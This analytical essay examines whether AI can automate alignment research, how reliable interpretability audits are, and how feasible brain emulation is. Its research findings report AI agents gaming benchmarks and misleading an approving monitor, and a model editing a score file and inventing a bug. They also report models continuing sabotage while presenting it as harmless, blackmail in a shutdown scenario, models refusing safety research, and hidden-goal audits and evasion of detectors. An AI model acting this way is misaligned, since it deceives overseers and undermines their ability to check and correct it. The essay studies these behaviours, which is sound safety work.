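The two models were also close in ability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Leike's plan needs many small steps like this one to work in succession. Soares objects that one of the steps won't be small, and this experiment gives no evidence either way. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a frontier model would normally receive.

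### Research questions without a score

Much of alignment research starts with a question and no agreed way to measure progress on it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work with "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review its attempt. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

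The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a certain type of model no longer matches what the model was designed for. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for its own reasoning, additional credit for experiments, and open access to the web.

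The agents did all the engineering without human help. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. Other evidence also points to rapid progress in this part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that AI systems reproduced about 20% of the published results in the CORE-Bench benchmark in 2024 and reached the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later.

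On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the paper on personas a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The second agent tried a few ways to detect a change in the data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that agent's paper, compared this to proving a general claim from a few examples.

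Both agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human authors' early ideas, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned about two days of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

AI reviewers told the agents about many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. This somewhat supports Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, since the AI reviewers recognised problems that the agents couldn't fix. But the agents' reviewer saw only bad papers, so we can't tell whether it would have rejected good ones too.

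MIRI's premise is that people will accept bad alignment research because it looks good. Here the experts had no trouble recognising bad research. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) made up or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught each one before the final draft. That is fairly reassuring about Opus 4.8, but the model was too weak a researcher to properly test the premise. The danger Yudkowsky described begins when an AI can write a paper that convinces such reviewers. The more immediate obstacle to automated alignment is that the agents can't do the open-ended part of the research.

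The evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts, had their own preferred answers, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the core team disclosed that they were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself without limit. To check whether the software around the model had caused the AI's mistakes, the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding system. That agent found a better dataset but used up its credit in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes. The researchers could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

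### When agents cheat on graded work

A score helps people judge research only if the AI can't raise it without doing the work. Chen and colleagues searched the records of all 1,601 methods their agents had tried and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated the benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. One agent planned to disguise data that resembled the test and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

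None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these attempts, and only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three of its leaderboard. But MIRI expects a more capable AI to work on convincing the reviewer, and the agents that misled the monitor did this on a small scale. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

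Cheating had a much larger effect when METR, a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways.

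| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts at the same tasks. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model could not fully automate AI research.

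These were software tasks, not alignment research, and they had clear rules and automatic tests. If people can't agree on a score there because the model exploits the tests, a good score on an alignment benchmark is weak evidence until somebody has checked how the agent got it. This supports MIRI's premise about persuasive errors, but METR was encouraged that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour and told METR about it, which suggested that the company could probably detect worse tendencies too. METR said it might become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. A confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the published account, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions.

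### Do models do safety research faithfully?

An AI could also do bad safety research on purpose. AISI has tested for this by placing models in simulated jobs at AI companies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier round tested four frontier models as coding assistants and found no confirmed sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research because they objected to its direction or scope, or to taking part in their own training.

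UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* expanded the test to 297 scenarios. Some of the research would have threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and again found that none of them sabotaged the work without prompting. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to do it.

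AISI also gave the models a work history in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the research, to see whether they would correct the damage or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases while its private reasoning showed otherwise. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5–8%. Models seldom start from a history like this, but they could in a laboratory where several models take turns on a project.

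For the models of 2026, these tests support Carlsmith's hope that the first useful AI researchers won't be scheming. One serious reservation is that all the models, when asked, could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use, so a scheming model could have behaved well because it recognised the test. Rare sabotage would also be hard to rule out. Finding none in 297 independent trials would still be consistent with a true rate of about 1%, which would matter to a company running thousands of agents.

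### The problem that nobody can score

Every success so far concerns the behaviour of models that already exist. None of these experiments tests whether a system would still accept correction once it was able to take over, which is the question that matters most to MIRI. Better scores on the benchmarks for the ten failures would be strong evidence about that question only if somebody had shown that the scores are connected to how such a system would behave.

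Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly for this reason. They cite *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which argues that an automated programme could fail even if a solution exists and no agent sabotages the work. Important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so the programme could produce a convincing case for safety with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that they had succeeded, whereas they would at least know not to go ahead if the project plainly found no solution.

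Agents have no score to improve for failures that lack a benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models to study. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of AI will have, using earlier generations as examples. This might work well if failures grow gradually out of earlier ones, but if Soares is right about the sharp left turn, the failure that matters most will have no earlier examples.

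MIRI's leaders had given reasons to discount such results before anyone obtained them. Yudkowsky had dismissed most of the field's output as predictable or worse, and he would probably count improvements to published methods for reducing sycophancy as predictable. Soares's reason for discounting a language model's skill with moral questions applies equally to a model that has learned to pass tests for deception. None of these experiments tried to supply the deep theory that both men think is missing.

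This position is consistent, but it makes MIRI's view hard to test with the experiments that other researchers find natural. MIRI's researchers could try a shadow evaluation, in which they give an agent a question in agent foundations that they have answered but not published, then grade its attempt themselves. If a plainly harmless AI answered it well, MIRI would have to give up its premise that useful work of this kind requires a dangerous AI. If the agent produced something persuasive and wrong, the experiment would show how easily experts in the field can miss the error.

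### What the companies report about their own research

The remaining premise is that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI at least as much as it speeds up alignment. The best figures on this come from AI companies, and outsiders can't check most of them. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

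By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure counts the time agents spend running. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

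Later that month, Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records.

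Neither company's headline figure separates alignment from other AI research, so the figures don't show which is gaining more. Anthropic did report that in one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for research done by AI. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes this computing more narrowly, as going to safety monitoring. Under either description, about seven times as much of the computing for AI-driven research went to other purposes. This shows that in 2026 Anthropic was mainly using automated research to develop AI further, but it does not prove MIRI's premise, since a small amount of computing might be enough for alignment.

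Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took half an hour. But some serious failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and researchers will need many such runs to detect them. Feedback on capabilities is easier to get. OpenAI also wrote that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

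Leike had hoped that a company worried about safety would move computing power from capabilities to alignment. OpenAI had a reason to do so in August 2026, when it restricted work on its new Astra models after finding evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to one type of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed. OpenAI did not report how much of the redirected work was alignment research. It expects computing power freed by restrictions to go to other research, but does not say that alignment would get priority.

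## Could interpretability show that an AI is safe enough to use?

The UK AI Security Institute found that AI models can often distinguish a safety test from real use, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The main safety argument for interpretability is that a developer who could see what a model was trying to do would not have to judge it by its behaviour alone. MIRI's leaders viewed interpretability more favourably than most other research, but they expected it to progress too slowly. They also did not think anyone would learn how to build a safe AI from detecting a dangerous one.

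### How researchers look inside a network

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which adds something to it. Gradient descent determines how each layer does this. Nobody labels the numbers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they mean. A single number rarely stands for a single idea, because a network represents more ideas than the list has numbers. Researchers therefore look for patterns across the whole list, called features, that each correspond to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the length of a line of text, or being in a test.

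If researchers know which concept they are looking for, they can collect examples with and without it and train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to tell the two groups apart. Probes take little compute, but they may detect information that the model holds and does not use, as Gurnee and colleagues point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). To find concepts that nobody thought to look for, researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of numbers as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. A person or another AI then reads the passages that activate an entry most strongly and guesses what the entry means.

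A circuit is a group of features in which some produce others. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A model reads the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", it combines the two names and looks up much of its stored information about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the text shows which fact is needed. It retrieves the sport only at the end of the phrase.

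Researchers test a proposed circuit by changing one part of it. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the question nor Claude's answer, but the researchers found the pattern for it partway through the calculation. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

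### What a certificate would have to show

The spider experiment explains one step in one answer. A certificate of safety would have to cover everything a system might do once people rely on it. Researchers would have to show that the system has no dangerous goal, which takes more than searching for one and finding nothing. Their tools would have to cover every part of the network where such a goal could be, and detect even goals built from concepts that people don't have. The result would also have to hold later, when the system has learned more or has a real chance to take over.

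Researchers would also have to measure how often the method is wrong, and for that they need models whose real goals they already know. They can make such models by training a fault into them, but a method that finds planted faults may miss faults that arise on their own. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, counted this lack of a ground truth among the field's basic limitations, along with the difficulty of proving that deception is absent. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, describes many unsolved problems in the field.

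### MIRI's verdict

In 2021, Yudkowsky had a low opinion of most alignment research, but he made an exception for Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability who had just helped found Anthropic. He said that Olah's work was at least "on a pathway to anything important at all". He still predicted that Olah would get "far too little done far too late". He expected that by the time somebody had built an AGI that nobody could align, researchers would have found an interesting pattern in layer 47 of the network but would not know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them.

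Soares was warmer in July 2022. He said that he "full-throatedly" endorsed more work on interpretability, and he thought it was one area that already received a reasonable share of the field's effort. But he thought it would solve the hard part of alignment only if it met three conditions:

- The tools keep working on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has gone through the sharp left turn.
- The AGI's design turns out to be especially easy to aim at a concept that people choose.
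- The tools give people such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

He was sceptical of all three. He expected interpretability to make some other plan work better, if anyone found one. He also thought researchers had set themselves much easier targets, and part of him expected their findings to make AI more capable long before they made it safe. Bensinger, who helped him write the essay, stressed the need for interpretability more strongly and called it the field's big bottleneck.

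Soares's conditions describe what it would take to build a safe AGI. Certifying one would take less, because it would only require recognising a safe AGI that somebody had already built. It would still require tools that work after the turn.

Yudkowsky added two objections in 2022. The first was that a warning would not solve the problem. If DeepMind discovered that a moderately strong AI was planning to kill people and refused to run it, he thought, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world two years later, and DeepMind would still not know how to build a stronger AI without such plans. The second was that developers would spoil a detector by training against it. Training an AI until the detector stops finding bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Baker and colleagues showed a small example of this in a 2025 experiment,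 where a model learned to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning.

The objection about warnings is weaker if developers have several candidate AIs, since they can discard those that fail and use one that passes. A clear warning might also persuade other developers to stop. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubted this, because outsiders might not accept that an AI is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour.

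### Asking an AI what it knows

Developers might also train a system to report what an AI knows. Christiano's Alignment Research Center posed this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and tampers with the camera so the picture stays the same. The AI may know the diamond is gone. But if people train the reporting system by approving answers that look right to them, it can score just as well by reporting what a person watching the camera would believe. The problem is to find a training method that produces honest reports instead.

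Soares discussed a plan of this kind in an imaginary conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Developers would train a second system, a reporter, alongside an AI as it grew into an AGI. The reporter would warn them when the AI began to consider deception, and a third system would use the reports to bring out the bad behaviour so that training could remove it. The imaginary Greenblatt argued that if gradient descent can create a mind, a similar process should be able to decode it.

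Soares saw two possible problems for this plan at the sharp left turn. He expected the AGI to gain much of its new ability outside gradient descent, so developers might see the bad behaviour and still be unable to train it away quickly. He also expected the AGI's concepts to change too fast for the reporter to keep up. He compared this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. Scientists decode the visual cortex and interpret the scans well for a long time, but can no longer do so once the animals invent language and start to reason about topology.

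If the reporter did keep up, it would have to understand an alien mind. Soares thought the first systems able to do that would probably have gone through the turn themselves, so developers would need some reason to trust the reporter as well. He considered honesty a particularly hard target because it depends on what the listener understands and on which simplifications would mislead them. In his view, nobody knew how to make a powerful AI pursue even something as simple as diamond, which is carbon atoms in a certain arrangement.

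This reply depends on the turn being sudden. If AI systems improve in small steps, developers can retrain the reporter after each step and compare its answers with the previous reporter's. The scientists in Soares's comparison also keep using tools they developed for the visual cortex, but interpretability researchers would presumably keep improving theirs.

### Certification by proof

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who took part in Yudkowsky's September 2021 discussion, wanted stronger assurance and proposed that nobody should run an AI system without a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within safe limits. He pointed out that a 500-line program can quickly check the 38,000 theorems in Metamath, a formal system, and that an early language model could already prove 56% of them. Special hardware would check each AI system's proof before running the system. Developers would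 start with very tight limits and relax them only after proving that this was safe.

Yudkowsky asked what researchers would prove in such a theorem. They can prove how large the rounding errors in a network's arithmetic can get, but he did not think the lethal danger came from rounding errors. He saw no way to get from facts about the arithmetic to what the system is trying to do in the world. Even if an AI stored its goal in a form that people could find and read, they would still have to judge informally whether that goal meant what they intended.

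Omohundro answered with the example of a robot butler that must not leave the premises. Engineers can formally describe the robot's position, the property's boundaries and the control program, and then prove that the program keeps the robot inside. The proof would guarantee this if the description was accurate. But Omohundro admitted that he was not sure how to constrain a system's use of language. That is a serious gap, because an AI that gives advice or designs proteins affects the world mainly through what people do with its output. A proof that the AI cannot leave its computer does not cover the effects of people following its instructions.

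### How much is a passed test worth?

Without a proof, developers have to rely on tests that are sometimes wrong. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models and 500 of them are misaligned. An interpretability test catches 95% of the misaligned models and wrongly rejects 1% of the aligned ones, so 25 misaligned models and 495 aligned ones pass. A model that passes has about a 5% chance of being misaligned (25 out of 520), compared with 50% before the test.

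Suppose the company has also trained its models against the test. If half of them are still misaligned but the test now catches only 50% of those, 250 misaligned models pass along with the 495 aligned ones. A model that passes gets the same certificate as before, but now has about a 34% chance of being misaligned.

The answer also depends heavily on how many candidates were misaligned to begin with:

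| Misaligned before the test | Misaligned among those that pass, if the test catches 95% | Misaligned among those that pass, if the test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 34% |
| 99% | 83% | 98% |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would start near the bottom row, where even a good test leaves most of the danger. But Yudkowsky said in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Even if every misaligned model would kill that many, a model that passed a test that catches 95% of misaligned models would meet his standard, unless more than about 95% of the candidates were misaligned. He and Soares mainly doubted that anyone would have such a test in time, or that it would work on an AGI.

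A company can keep a test out of training and still select for misaligned models that pass it. Suppose it discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes. If every model is misaligned and has an independent 5% chance of passing, one will probably pass within fourteen attempts.

### Finding faults that researchers planted

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could discover a goal hidden in a model. They trained the model to believe that reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who did not know about the goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only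 question the model, did not.

This result is encouraging, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model, so it does not show that interpretability would have been enough without the data.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more discouraging result in the same year. It tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that were absent from the training examples. Simple probes of the model's raw internal numbers did better than probes of the autoencoder's features, and the team cut back its work on autoencoders. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. But probes are trained on labelled examples, and nobody has examples of a superintelligence secretly planning to take over, as developers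 do of harmful requests.

By December 2025 the team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argued for work that researchers can check on today's models and that has a clear connection to safety. It drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude Sonnet model realised it was being tested, in which the simple method of strengthening or weakening an internal pattern worked better than more complex ones. The change was a sensible response to disappointing results, but it also meant that a leading team chose less ambitious goals three years after Soares complained that the field's goals were not ambitious enough.

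In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal state into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the internal numbers would affect the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. The lens therefore finds words that a given state generally makes the model more likely to produce, even if it does not produce them this time.

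Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on the model with the hidden goal from the 2025 audit. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared repeatedly among the top 25 entries, even when the user only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden goal, or when an older version of the technique, the logit lens, was used on the model with the hidden goal. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew what the model was hiding. An auditor who did not would have had to pick out these two words from ordinary entries such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt".

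The researchers also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They compared three versions from different stages of its training with a version that had never learned about the cheats. They gave each version 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among the top ten. When they made the answer begin with "I", these words were common in the three versions and almost absent in the comparison version.

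This result has two weaknesses as evidence for a certificate. The suspicious words were already common in a version that had read documents about the cheats but had not yet practised coding tasks, so the lens may partly detect knowledge of cheating rather than an intention to cheat. The lens also found nothing when the requests did not involve coding, so an auditor who tried only other subjects would have cleared the model.

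### Looking inside models before release

AI companies usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing its abilities and the risks they tested for. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, included interpretability results alongside tests of behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to several episodes from Anthropic's audit of the model. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In another, the model failed to find a bug in a program, so it inserted one and planned to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course, and "fake" before the model wrote any word about deception.

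The lens helped to explain these episodes, but auditors could already see the misconduct in the transcripts. To certify an AI as safe enough to use, they would need the lens to find misconduct that other methods had missed, and to know how often the lens misses misconduct too.

A test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to that. The researchers gave it a scenario in which an AI email assistant discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the scenario, and in 71% of the runs the model wrote in its reasoning that this was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for 28 such words from its internal state, the model mentioned a test in 3% of the runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

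This is good evidence that the model's perfect record depended partly on recognising the test. Anyone who relied on its behaviour alone would have been too confident. Still, the model refused in the other 167 runs, often because it considered blackmail wrong whatever its situation. The researchers also chose the words from the same six versions of the scenario they used for the test, and removing the patterns may have changed the model in other ways.

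According to Anthropic, the patterns the lens reads make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers showed Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked to. It had evidently stored the language somewhere else as well. Gurnee and colleagues accept that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass the lens in the same way.

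The lens also detects only concepts whose names fit in a single token (a word or piece of a word), and it doesn't show how those concepts relate. If "blackmail" and "wrong" both appear, an auditor can't tell from the list alone whether the model is rejecting blackmail or has noticed somebody else doing it. The researchers can't make sense of some lists.

Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda predicts that the lens will be moderately useful for suggesting explanations that auditors had not considered, but he expects it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He adds that basically no existing interpretability technique can reliably flag everything important.

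### From reading a goal to changing it

Two of Soares's conditions concern aiming an AGI, and the same research gives some evidence about them. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Claude's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" during four different questions, Claude gave China's capital, language, continent and currency. A present-day model therefore has at least some shared internal concepts that people can find and edit, and editing one can change several kinds of answer.

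The researchers also tried to change what a model considers when it acts. They interrupted the model partway through 10,000 tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on these reflections. They then tested it without interruptions in 27 cases where an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the model's average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honest" and "ethical" had become more common in the lens. When the researchers removed 176 of these patterns, the score rose to 0.22.

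This goes some way towards meeting Soares's third condition, since the researchers changed a model's behaviour by changing what it represents internally, and could show that the change worked through those patterns. In a second test, on role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, removing the patterns undid only part of the improvement. Both tests used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that isn't capable of taking over, so they give no evidence about whether the method would still work on a model that is.

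The technique could also make the lens a less reliable detector. If developers train a model so that "honest" and "ethical" appear in the lens, auditors can no longer treat those words as independent evidence of honesty. They would have to repeat the removal experiment, or use a method that the developers did not use in training.

### How much should developers rely on it?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and he hoped developers would eventually examine a model much as doctors use a brain scan. Looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically instead of discovering them one at a time. Companies could then use AI in finance and other settings where a few mistakes would be very harmful. Amodei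 also worried that AI was advancing too fast for these tools to arrive in time, which is close to Yudkowsky's prediction about Olah.

Nanda published his doubts a few weeks later. He did not expect any current research to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. A sufficiently intelligent system can fool tests of its behaviour, but he thought critics of those tests often failed to hold interpretability to the same standard. He wanted developers to combine many imperfect methods, including traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

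The earlier example shows when adding a second test would help. Suppose the company adds a behavioural test that misses 20% of misaligned models and, like the first test, wrongly rejects 1% of aligned ones. If the two tests fail independently, only 5 of the 500 misaligned models pass both, and a certified model has about a 1% chance of being misaligned. But if the 25 misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance stays at about 5%. A model that deliberately hides its goals is likely to be good at passing both. Developers can also monitor what a model writes while it reasons, but researchers have reported that this writing is becoming harder to read.

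*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is harsher, arguing that people can probably achieve most of the field's aims, especially detecting deception, better without interpretability. The blackmail experiment is a fair reply, because the researchers learned something by editing the model's internal state that 180 ordinary runs had not shown. A more realistic scenario might have shown it too, but realistic scenarios get harder to write as models get better at recognising tests.

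Nanda and Soares both want more interpretability research, and neither expects it to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe. Nanda thinks people who get the early stages right can be fairly confident that a system is not sabotaging them. That confidence would be very useful for the roughly human-level AI researchers in Leike's plan, whose work people can partly check by other means. It would help much less with an AGI strong enough to end the acute risk period, because its builders would have to trust it in a situation that none of their tests had covered.

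## Could people be emulated on computers before AGI is built?

In whole brain emulation, researchers would copy a particular person's brain into software and run it. The emulation could then do alignment research, starting out with a human being's values. This would avoid the problem interpretability researchers face, which is making an alien mind trustworthy by looking inside it. MIRI's leaders like this idea more than almost any other, but they don't expect anyone to finish it before somebody builds AGI. The evidence up to 2026 supports their view of the timing. Scientists have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, but nobody has fully emulated even a worm with 300 neurons.

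### From a brain to a running program

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap drawn up after a 2007 workshop in Oxford, distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, from a simulation, which reproduces only some of its properties. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. If a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

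The work has four steps:

1. Technicians preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they have to record its living activity beforehand.
2. Software lines up the pictures, traces every neuron from slice to slice, and finds the synapses where neurons connect. People then correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, called a connectome.
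3. Modellers write equations for how each cell responds to its inputs.
4. A computer runs all the equations together, linked to a simulated body and surroundings, and updates the connections as the emulated brain learns.

Sandberg and Bostrom's most important hypothesis was that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought. They would instead need a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this gave emulation a well-defined goal that seemed reachable by extrapolating existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success.

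### Why a map of the worm was not enough

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the wiring diagram of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, after fifteen years of tracing its neurons by hand on printed photographs. The worm is still hard to emulate because the diagram leaves out most of what the third step needs.

One of the simplest neuron models, called leaky integrate-and-fire, shows what is missing. The voltage V of a cell changes according to

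τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I

where I is the current arriving from other cells, R is the cell's electrical resistance, V_rest is the voltage it returns to when nothing arrives, and τ sets how quickly it returns. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and V resets. A connectome shows which cells contribute to I. It doesn't give τ, R or the threshold, and electron microscope pictures contain only limited information about whether a synapse excites the next cell or inhibits it, and how strongly. Two brains with the same wiring could therefore behave quite differently.

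*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews further complications with the worm. Most of its neurons seem to send graded signals instead of firing. One team stimulated individual neurons and watched how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some neurons release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. Two worms of the same age can also differ in as many as 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

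OpenWorm, a volunteer project begun in 2011, had measurements for only a small subset of the worm's ion channels (the pores that let current into a cell) and had to infer the rest from other species. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, covers 136 of the neurons and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards food. This is progress, but different cell settings can produce the same crawl, so the match doesn't show that the model's settings are right. To check them, researchers would need to record far more of the living worm. So far they have recorded only about half of its neurons at once.

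Another group trained networks to predict neural activity from recordings of 284 worms, without modeling the biology. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. The group's scaling trend suggests that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### A mapped fly and an "uploaded" one

The fly has given more encouraging results. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections. People had spent 33 person-years correcting the software's tracing. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They guessed from the images which synapses excite and which inhibit, gave every neuron the same basic properties, and tuned only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model still agreed with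 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly on feeding and grooming.

So wiring reveals a good deal about simple behaviour. But Shiu's model has no learning, hormones or spontaneous activity, and an emulated researcher would be useless if it couldn't learn.

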